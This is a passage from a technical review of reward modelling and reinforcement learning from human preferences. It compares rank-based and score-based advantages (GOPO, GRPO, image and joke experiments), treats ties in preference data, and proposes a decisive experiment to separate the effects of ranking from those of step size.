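In their other experiment, a Gemma model trained only on clear wins ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its predicted probabilities had a cross-entropy of 6.48 against those of the larger model. Always predicting 50% would have given 0.69. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the cross-entropy fell to 0.60 and accuracy rose to 94.7%. A reward model can therefore order responses well even when the gaps between its scores are very inaccurate, and better training data can correct the gaps without making the order worse.

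### What happens when people can't declare a tie

Most preference datasets force a choice. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, work out the effect if people who see no difference choose at random. Let $\theta \ge 1$ control how readily people would declare a tie, with $\theta=1$ meaning never. For a true gap $\Delta$, ordinary Bradley-Terry training learns

$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}} .$$

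With $\theta=3$, equally good responses would tie half the time. True gaps of 0.1, 1 and 3 then become 0.075, 0.77 and 2.54. Small gaps shrink by a quarter, and no gap shrinks by more than 0.51. This bias is mild compared with ranking, which could make all three gaps equal, and a developer who knows $\theta$ can reverse it. In a test on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO with the correction built in won 55.8% of decided comparisons with ordinary DPO according to one language-model judge and 53.7% according to another. The value of $\theta$ was chosen by its test accuracy on a smaller model.

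Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, show that treating ties as wins in training can make a model's translations worse. They generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to DPO, with the slightly higher score marked as the winner, lowered translation quality at nearly every distance from the reference model. Marking them as ties, in a loss that allows for ties, avoided this decline. Group ranking has the same problem as marking a winner in a tied pair, because it turns even the smallest score difference into a full step in rank.

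### Do larger gaps predict agreement?

Several studies suggest that a reward model's preference between two responses is more reliable when the gap between their scores is large. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on feedback from real conversations and tests them on pairs with a known better response. Accuracy rose when only the pairs with larger gaps were kept, and the paper concludes that the gap is a reliable proxy for confidence. The raw gaps still had to be converted to probabilities, which the paper does by fitting a scale and an offset on half of the test data.

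*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that one reward model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with human ratings over 500 pairs, which fell to 0.11 as the test narrowed to the pairs on which annotators disagreed most. Some of that fall is inevitable because disputed pairs leave less variation to predict, but the model's ranking is still least reliable where people disagree most.

Afsharrad and colleagues tried to predict the strength of a preference directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model together with thresholds that divide score gaps into seven levels, from much worse to much better. On 448 test pairs, it predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to reward models that were already trained achieved at most 16.1% and 48.7%. About 55% of the pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which uses the same data,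 were ties or slight preferences, so always answering "about equal" would come within one level roughly that often. The jointly trained model clearly learned something about strength, but the thresholds added afterwards may have done worse than a constant guess.

The new model also made fewer ordering errors on RewardBench, 282 compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and the average score gap in those errors fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because the two models may use different scales, and shrinking all of a model's scores would also shrink the gap.

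### Equally good answers

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong is larger than the gap between the best and worst right answers. Results for 21 leading reward models and language-model judges ranged from 67 to 91 out of 100. These results combine both requirements, so they don't show how often a model met the second, but a high result would be hard to achieve without meeting it.

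Ranking cannot meet the second requirement when a group has three or more right answers with different scores. If six of eight responses are right, the best right answer is five steps above the worst right answer, which is only one step above the best wrong answer. Suppose the six right answers score between 5.0 and 5.1 and the two wrong ones score 0. The choice of colour correctly makes little difference to the raw scores, but after ranking it makes a bigger difference than being right.

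### Which rewards have a trustworthy level?

The case for discarding magnitudes is mainly a case against models trained on comparisons. Other sources of reward have different weaknesses.

| Source of reward | Level | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison-trained model | Not comparable between prompts | Large gaps are informative, but their units need checking |
| Ratings and rubric scores | Meaningful if it matches human judgement | Steps may be uneven |
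| Verifier | Reliable if the check is sound | Pass against fail is reliable, but partial credit may not be |
| Measured cost | Reliable | Reliable in the measured unit |

Ratings give a reward model an absolute level of quality to learn. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, its scores mostly stayed within that range, so a developer could keep every response above 3. It also ordered pairs about as well as their weighted Bradley-Terry model, with 93.0% accuracy on RewardBench against 92.7%. But annotators use scales differently. *PEBS* (2026) warns that pooling ratings from 0 to 100 makes these habits look like differences in quality, and it estimates a separate correction for each annotator. Ratings are also coarse. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings.

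A language model that scores responses against a rubric can get the level wrong even when the rubric is clear. In *CogEvol* (2026), which trains a model to create learning pages, the automatic reward averaged 0.54 while human ratings averaged 0.25. On one subset the reward was too low, by a larger margin, so subtracting a constant would not fix the error. *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, found good overall agreement between a model judge and human annotators on a scale from 1 to 5, but both annotators gave a 5 to every answer that the judge had given a 4. The judge's distinction between 4 and 5 was meaningless, though removing it would not have changed the judge's pass-or-fail decisions.

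Rubric scores can also tie when they shouldn't. Yang and colleagues found that judges that score translations one at a time often give the maximum to several of very different quality. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole group at once raised its average ranking accuracy from 56% to 70%, but the resulting scores have no absolute scale. Developers may therefore want one judgement to rank the outputs and another to measure their absolute quality.

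A verifier's scores of 0 and 1 mean the same on every prompt, as long as the program checks the right thing. Malik and colleagues used programs to check whether responses followed precise instructions, but they checked every math example by hand because automatic answer extraction was too brittle. Partial credit is less trustworthy than the final pass-or-fail result, as the stalled training on programming puzzles showed.

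The case for keeping magnitude is strongest for measured quantities, such as running time, money spent or battery charge used. Ten seconds is twice as long as five on every prompt, and zero has a fixed meaning. This reasoning doesn't extend to a neural network that learns to predict harm from human comparisons and safety labels, which is still a reward model even if its developers call its output a cost.

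## Do models trained on ranks learn faster or slower?

If the magnitudes in a reward model's scores were mostly noise, a policy trained on ranks should learn at least as fast as one trained on scores. Direct comparisons give mixed results. Ranks did better in a set of language-model runs on summarising and chat, did worse in an image model and a joke-writing model, and roughly matched z-scores in an imitation experiment. Some of these differences may come from the size of the training signal, which several of the experiments changed along with the transform.

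### Half the steps

Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, once with GOPO's ranks and once with GRPO's z-scores. The tasks were summarising posts, answering chat prompts and following precise instructions. GOPO had the higher average reward-model score throughout training, on both training and held-out prompts. With the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO reached GRPO's best held-out score at step 100 of 200 on summarising and at step 125 of 200 on chat. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model, it reached GRPO's best score on summarising at step 250 of 500.

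GOPO's lead in average raw scores is some evidence that discarding magnitudes did little harm here, because those averages reflect the size of gains. The evidence is limited, though, because summaries and everyday chat offer few chances for a rare disaster.

Choi and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare the two policies' responses at matched steps. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won most of them won the comparison. The table shows GOPO's win rates averaged over all checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

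| Model | Summaries: average | Summaries: below 50% | Chat: average | Chat: below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 55.4% | 0 of 30 | 51.2% | 8 of 30 |
| 4B | 53.2% | 5 of 30 | 52.9% | 4 of 30 |
| 8B | 57.2% | 0 of 24 | 53.3% | 5 of 24 |

GOPO usually won, but by modest margins, and its best single result was 62%. It lost 22 of the 168 comparisons, so the paper goes too far in concluding that GOPO is guaranteed to tie or win no matter when training stops.

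GPT-5 also compared GRPO's final policy with GOPO's policy from the step where GOPO matched GRPO's best score. GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time, so it had reached about the same quality sooner. If ranks only speed up training, GOPO's lead should shrink as GRPO catches up. That happened with the 4-billion-parameter model on summaries, where GOPO's win rate averaged 56.6% over the first three checkpoints and 49.8% over the last three. But with the largest model on chat, GOPO's win rate rose from 50% over the first two checkpoints to 57% over the last two.

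### How much of the speed comes from larger advantages?

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's. They are evenly spaced with a step of $4/(G-1)$, and the variance of $G$ evenly spaced numbers is $(G^2-1)/12$ times the square of the step. Since they average zero, their mean square is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i^2=\frac{16}{(G-1)^2}\cdot\frac{G^2-1}{12}=\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)} .$$

In groups of eight, ranked advantages have a mean square of 1.71, while z-scores always have a mean square of 1. A typical ranked advantage is therefore 1.31 times as large as a typical z-score, 1.31 being the square root of 1.71. The mean square of ranked advantages is 4 in groups of two and falls towards 1.33 as groups get larger.

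Choi and colleagues derive this formula and prove that the random part of the update grows in proportion to the mean square if different responses' contributions to the gradient are uncorrelated. They connect the increase to the high entropy of evenly spaced values, but the increase depends on the limits they chose. For groups of eight, spacing the ranks evenly from 1.53 to −1.53 instead of from 2 to −2 would give a mean square of 1.

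Larger updates also move the policy further from where it started. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$, the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one is approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}F\,g ,$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. Multiplying the gradient by 1.31 multiplies this divergence by 1.71. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that GOPO uses up its KL budget faster. They did set a budget, stopping each larger model once GOPO had moved as far from its reference model as the smallest model did in 500 steps. But they compared GOPO with GRPO at equal steps and not at equal KL, so the GOPO policy had probably moved further in most comparisons.

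A 31% larger step doesn't by itself explain why training time would halve, because GOPO would still need 76% as many steps if progress were proportional to step size. A slightly higher final reward can make the saving look much larger. Suppose GRPO's reward after $t$ steps is $1-e^{-t/50}$, so that it reaches 0.982 at step 200. A method that learned 31% faster would reach 0.982 at step 153. If its reward also levelled off at 1.05 instead of 1, it would get there at step 104.

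The choice of optimiser matters too. Many developers train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by a running average of its recent gradient size. This largely cancels a constant factor in every advantage, but the factor still weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Multiplying all the advantages by 1.31 with $\beta$ fixed shifts that balance as much as dividing $\beta$ by 1.31. A weaker penalty lets the policy drift further and reach a higher reward, which is the pattern GOPO shows.

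One more run per model, using GRPO with its z-scores multiplied by 1.31, would help to settle this. If those runs learned as fast as GOPO, GOPO's speed would not be due to ranking.

### An image model trained on scores, ranks and winners

Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, found that an image model learned less from ranks than from scores. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, trains on images that people had already collected, up to 30 for each prompt. The reward model PickScore scores every image, and the method turns the scores $r_i$ for one prompt into weights:

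$$w_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}-\frac1N ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $\tau$ is a temperature (unrelated to the scoring error that $\tau$ stood for earlier). A low temperature concentrates the weight on the best image. The model that they trained, Stable Diffusion 1.5, makes images by removing noise step by step. The method trains it to remove noise from images with positive weights better than the reference model does, and from images with negative weights worse. A penalty $\lambda$ limits the change. The best improvement for image $i$ is $Nw_i/2\lambda$, so it grows with the weight and shrinks with the penalty.

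In the rank-only version, each score becomes $(N-\text{rank}_i)/(N-1)$, which falls in equal steps from 1 for the best image to 0 for the worst. The winner-only version gives the best image 1 and all the others 0. The table shows two of the five automatic measures that Wang and colleagues used. ImageReward is a reward model that was not used in training.

| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
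|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.243 | 0.165 |
| Ranks only | 21.726 | 0.579 |
| Scores, with a penalty five times as large | 21.733 | 0.534 |
| Scores, with added random noise | 21.759 | 0.699 |
| Winner only | 21.935 | 0.780 |
| Scores | 21.992 | 0.811 |

On both measures, training on ranks produced about 64% of the improvement that training on full scores did. Losing the gaps between scores can't be the whole reason, because the winner-only version also discards the order of the losing images, yet it produced 92% of the improvement on PickScore and 95% on ImageReward.

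The noise test supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues added random errors to the training scores with a standard deviation of 1, larger than the total 0.75-point gain in PickScore from training. Noise of that size would put many images in the wrong order. The model trained on these noisy scores still beat the one trained on exact ranks on all five measures. Using ranks either distributed the weight badly across the images or made the weights too small.

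With ranks, the temperature determines how the weight is spread across images. Wang and colleagues do not state the temperature for the rank-only run, but they describe the rest of the training setup as unchanged, and the default for this model is 0.05. At 0.05 with 30 images, the best image gets 50% of the weight before $1/N$ is subtracted, the second 25% and the third 12.5%. Those shares stay the same even if the second image is far worse than the first. The winner-only version gives practically all the weight to the best image. Full scores can do the same when one image stands out, and can divide the weight when several are nearly tied for first.

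The rank-only version also has smaller weights. For a list of 30, their root mean square is 56% of the winner-only version's at a temperature of 0.05, and it would be only 5% at a temperature of 1. Smaller weights may explain why ranks did poorly, because they reduce the target improvements, as a larger penalty does, and scores with a fivefold penalty produced almost the same PickScore as ranks. However, training on full scores at a temperature of 1 should also have made the weights smaller unless the images' scores were several points apart, and it still reached 21.978. The experiment shows that this version of ranking worked poorly but does not show why. Rescaling the ranked weights to match the size of the others would have been a fairer test.

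### Jokes with flatter weights

Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorGen*, report the largest drop from ranking. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. A larger language model compared the jokes for each prompt in pairs, and they turned the results into Elo ratings, the kind of score that chess players get from wins and losses. They then converted each joke's rating into a z-score within its group or into a rank from 1 to −1. Training copies every joke with the weight

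$$w_i=\frac{e^{A_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{24}e^{A_j/T}},\qquad T=1.$$

On 50 news headlines, the model trained with z-scores had a rating of 1093.5 and the one trained with ranks had 955.2. With that gap, the z-score model should win about 69% of their head-to-head comparisons. The 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

However, the z-scored advantages had a standard deviation of 1, while the ranked advantages had a standard deviation of 0.602. Because the formula puts the advantages in an exponent, a smaller spread makes the weights more equal. With ranks from 1 to −1, the best of 24 jokes gets 9.5% of the weight and the worst 12 together get 26%. Stretching the ranks to a standard deviation of 1 would give the best joke 13.9% and the worst 12 together 15%. Setting $T=0.602$ for the ranked version would have had the same effect.

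Flatter weights do more harm in this method than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because every weight is positive. A joke with a negative advantage gets less weight, but training still makes the model more likely to write it. Ajayi and Mitra started both runs from a model they had already trained on the ten best jokes per prompt, and that model had a rating of 1145.2. Both runs lowered the rating, perhaps because they added back the 14 weaker jokes. The ranked run gave those jokes more weight than it would have with the same spread as the z-scores, and its rating fell further.

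Ajayi and Mitra blame the large drop in the first pair of runs on the forced symmetry of ranks, which they say penalised good jokes and rewarded poor ones. Ranking jokes by their ratings does not put a worse joke above a better one, so the flatter weights are a more likely cause, but their data can't rule out a loss from discarding the ratings' magnitudes. The drop did not recur in a second pair of runs, where the model wrote out its reasoning before the joke. Ranks finished at 949.7 and z-scores at 957.4, with overlapping intervals.

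### Ranks with the step size held fixed

Applying GRPO's usual standardisation after ranking removes the difference in size. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a method that gives responses evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1 and then turns them into z-scores. The best of eight responses gets about 1.43 if all eight follow the required format, well below GOPO's 2. Pref-GRPO also standardised its win rates, and it gained less than a point on each of two image tests from ranking the same reward model's scores.

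Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for language models in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5 using only its text. A critic learns to score GPT-5's responses above the small model's, and the small model trains by GRPO on the critic's scores for eight of its own responses. During the critic's training, a penalty pushes each group of eight scores towards the spacing of a normal distribution.

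Cui and colleagues transform the scores before GRPO standardises them. Their preferred transform raises the size of each z-score to the power 1.5 and keeps its sign, which stretches large gaps and shrinks small ones. The Gaussian-rank alternative replaces the scores with eight fixed values spaced like a normal sample. Because standardisation comes last, all versions produce advantages with a mean square of 1.

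The table gives results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student. A language model scored each response against a reference answer. A score of 50 would mean the two were equally good.

| Transform before standardising | Chat prompts | Average of three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary z-scores) | 46.40 | not reported |
| Larger lead for the winner | 46.44 | 46.41 |
| Gaussian ranks | 46.69 | 46.35 |
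| Quantile remapping | 46.63 | 46.74 |
| Power of 1.5 | 47.36 | 47.13 |

On the chat prompts, the model trained on ranks scored 0.29 points higher than the one trained on ordinary z-scores and 0.67 points lower than the one trained with the power transform. The 0.29-point difference is probably noise. Quantile remapping also keeps only the order of the scores and can use the same normal spacing, yet its results differ from those of Gaussian ranks by 0.39 points on the other three tests.

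The critic's penalty also makes this a weak test of ranks against z-scores. If the penalty worked perfectly, every group of critic scores would already be spaced like Gaussian ranks, and replacing the scores with those ranks would change nothing after standardisation. The penalty has a small weight, so the match is imperfect, but the two versions should still give similar results.

The power transform's lead doesn't prove that magnitudes helped either. If the rewards in every group had perfectly normal spacing, its eight advantages would always be ±1.81, ±0.79, ±0.32 and ±0.06. A rank formula could assign the same values and produce identical updates. The standardised Gaussian ranks are ±1.66, ±0.96, ±0.53 and ±0.17, so they put less weight on the best and worst responses. The power transform's gain could therefore come from concentrating the update on those responses rather than from information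 in the critic's gaps. Cui and colleagues did not test a rank formula with the power transform's values.

They measured how the power transform's benefit changed with more training. After one round of adversarial training, the 3-billion-parameter student scored 2.67 points higher with the transform than with ordinary z-scores from the same penalised critic. After two rounds, the lead was 0.67 points. For the smaller student, it fell from 0.96 to 0.32 points. Exaggerating the large gaps mostly made these students learn sooner, since students trained without it nearly caught up. Choi and colleagues report the same kind of advantage for ranks.

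*ODRPO* (2026) treats rewards with only a few possible values as ordered levels instead of numbers, so that an extreme value can't dominate the update. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised GRPO's win rate on an AlpacaEval test from 56.9% to 58.1% and a factual-grounding score from 0.190 to 0.200. The result supports distrusting the numerical gaps between levels. It is weaker evidence for ranking responses within a group, where a response's reward depends on how many others it beats.

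### How much information does an order contain?

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the same question since long before language models. Suppose that some of a policy's responses contain a summary and the others don't, and that a summary raises the score by a small fixed amount. A t-test looks for the effect by comparing the average scores, as mean-centred training does. A rank test compares the average ranks instead. Its relative efficiency $e$ shows how many responses the t-test needs for each response that the rank test needs to detect the same small effect. For large samples, if $f$ is the density of the scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation,

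$$e=12\,\sigma^2\left(\int f(r)^2\,dr\right)^{2}.$$

For a normal distribution, the integral is $1/(2\sigma\sqrt\pi)$, so $e=3/\pi$, or about 95.5%. (This is the square of the 0.98 correlation between normal scores and their quantiles from the previous section.) Extreme scores disturb averages more than they do ranks, so heavy tails favour the rank test. For the double-exponential distribution, whose tails are heavier than normal, $e$ is 150%. Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1956 that $e$ is at least 86.4% for every continuous distribution, as long as the effect shifts all scores by the same amount.

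Ranking within small groups loses more efficiency, because each response is compared with only a few others. If the scores have the same spread in every group, ranking within groups of $G$ responses multiplies the efficiency by $G/(G+1)$.

| Responses per group | Normal scores | Double-exponential scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 100% |
| 4 | 76% | 120% |
| 8 | 85% | 133% |
| Very many | 95.5% | 150% |

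With groups of eight, ranks need about 18% more responses than mean-centred scores to find the same direction if the scores are normally distributed, and 25% fewer if they are double-exponential. Neither figure is close to the halving of training steps that Choi and colleagues report. Tests of a single effect are only a rough guide to training, and GOPO was compared with z-scores, which already limit outliers. Still, the figures suggest that switching to ranks would not by itself double the speed unless the scores had very heavy tails.

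The efficiencies also suggest that finding a direction from ranks is cheap. The larger cost may lie in how training divides its effort, since quantile rewards move the policy equally far from the reference model on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum's runs fit this view, because discarding the gaps in pairs of normal scores should require only about 57% more data, yet their sign-trained model had not caught up after seven times as many steps. (The loss functions differed too, so the division of effort may not be the only cause.)

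The efficiency formula does not apply when a habit usually helps but occasionally does great harm, as in the medical example. With enough data, a t-test would then favor the policy with the higher mean reward, but a rank test would favor the one with the lower mean, and more data would make the rank test's result more statistically significant.

### A decisive comparison

An experiment could separate the effect of ranking from that of larger advantage values by training the same model with several kinds of advantage. The versions in the table start from the same policy and use the same prompts and reward, with eight responses per prompt.

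| Advantages | Mean square | What the version keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred, divided by the batch's standard deviation | 1 | Order, relative gaps and spread |
| Mean-centred, with spreads swapped between prompts | 1 | Order and relative gaps, with false spreads |
| Z-scores | 1 | Order and relative gaps |
| Ranks from 1.53 to −1.53 | 1 | Order |
| Ranks from 2 to −2, as in GOPO | 1.71 | Order |

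GOPO's speed would come from the size of its advantages if the last version learned faster than the ranks with smaller limits, and those ranks learned only as fast as z-scores. The version with swapped spreads tests whether a prompt's spread contains useful information. It multiplies each group's z-scores by the standard deviation of another group chosen at random, so the batch keeps the same mixture of large and small updates. If this version did as well as the one with the true spreads, those spreads would contain little useful information.

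Matching the advantages doesn't guarantee that the policies move at the same rate, so the developers would also compare versions at the same average KL divergence from the reference model, such as 1, 2 and 4 nats. They would tune the learning rate separately for each version and save the policy often. The reward at a given KL shows how effectively a version improves reward by moving that far, and the number of training steps shows how quickly it got there. They should also record the KL on each prompt but not equalise it, because how ranking divides movement between prompts is one of its main effects.

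The test prompts need to cover rare, serious failures as well as style. Mean utility can measure how serious those failures are, which a win rate can't, but only if the utilities come from measured losses or people's stated values rather than from the reward model that trained the policies. Reporting the average utility of the worst 1% of responses would show whether a small gain in the mean comes with a few disastrous responses.

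Each version should be trained twice, once on the true utilities and once on a reward model's estimates of them. The true utilities have the correct magnitudes, so any drop in performance from ranking at equal KL comes from discarding them. With the estimates, ranking might make up some or all of that drop by ignoring errors in the gaps between rewards.

The differences could be small enough to need a large test. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 2,200 prompts to distinguish a 53% win rate from 50%, and about 4,700 responses from each policy to distinguish a 1% failure rate from 0.5%. More prompts don't average out the variation between training runs, so each version would also need several runs with different random seeds.
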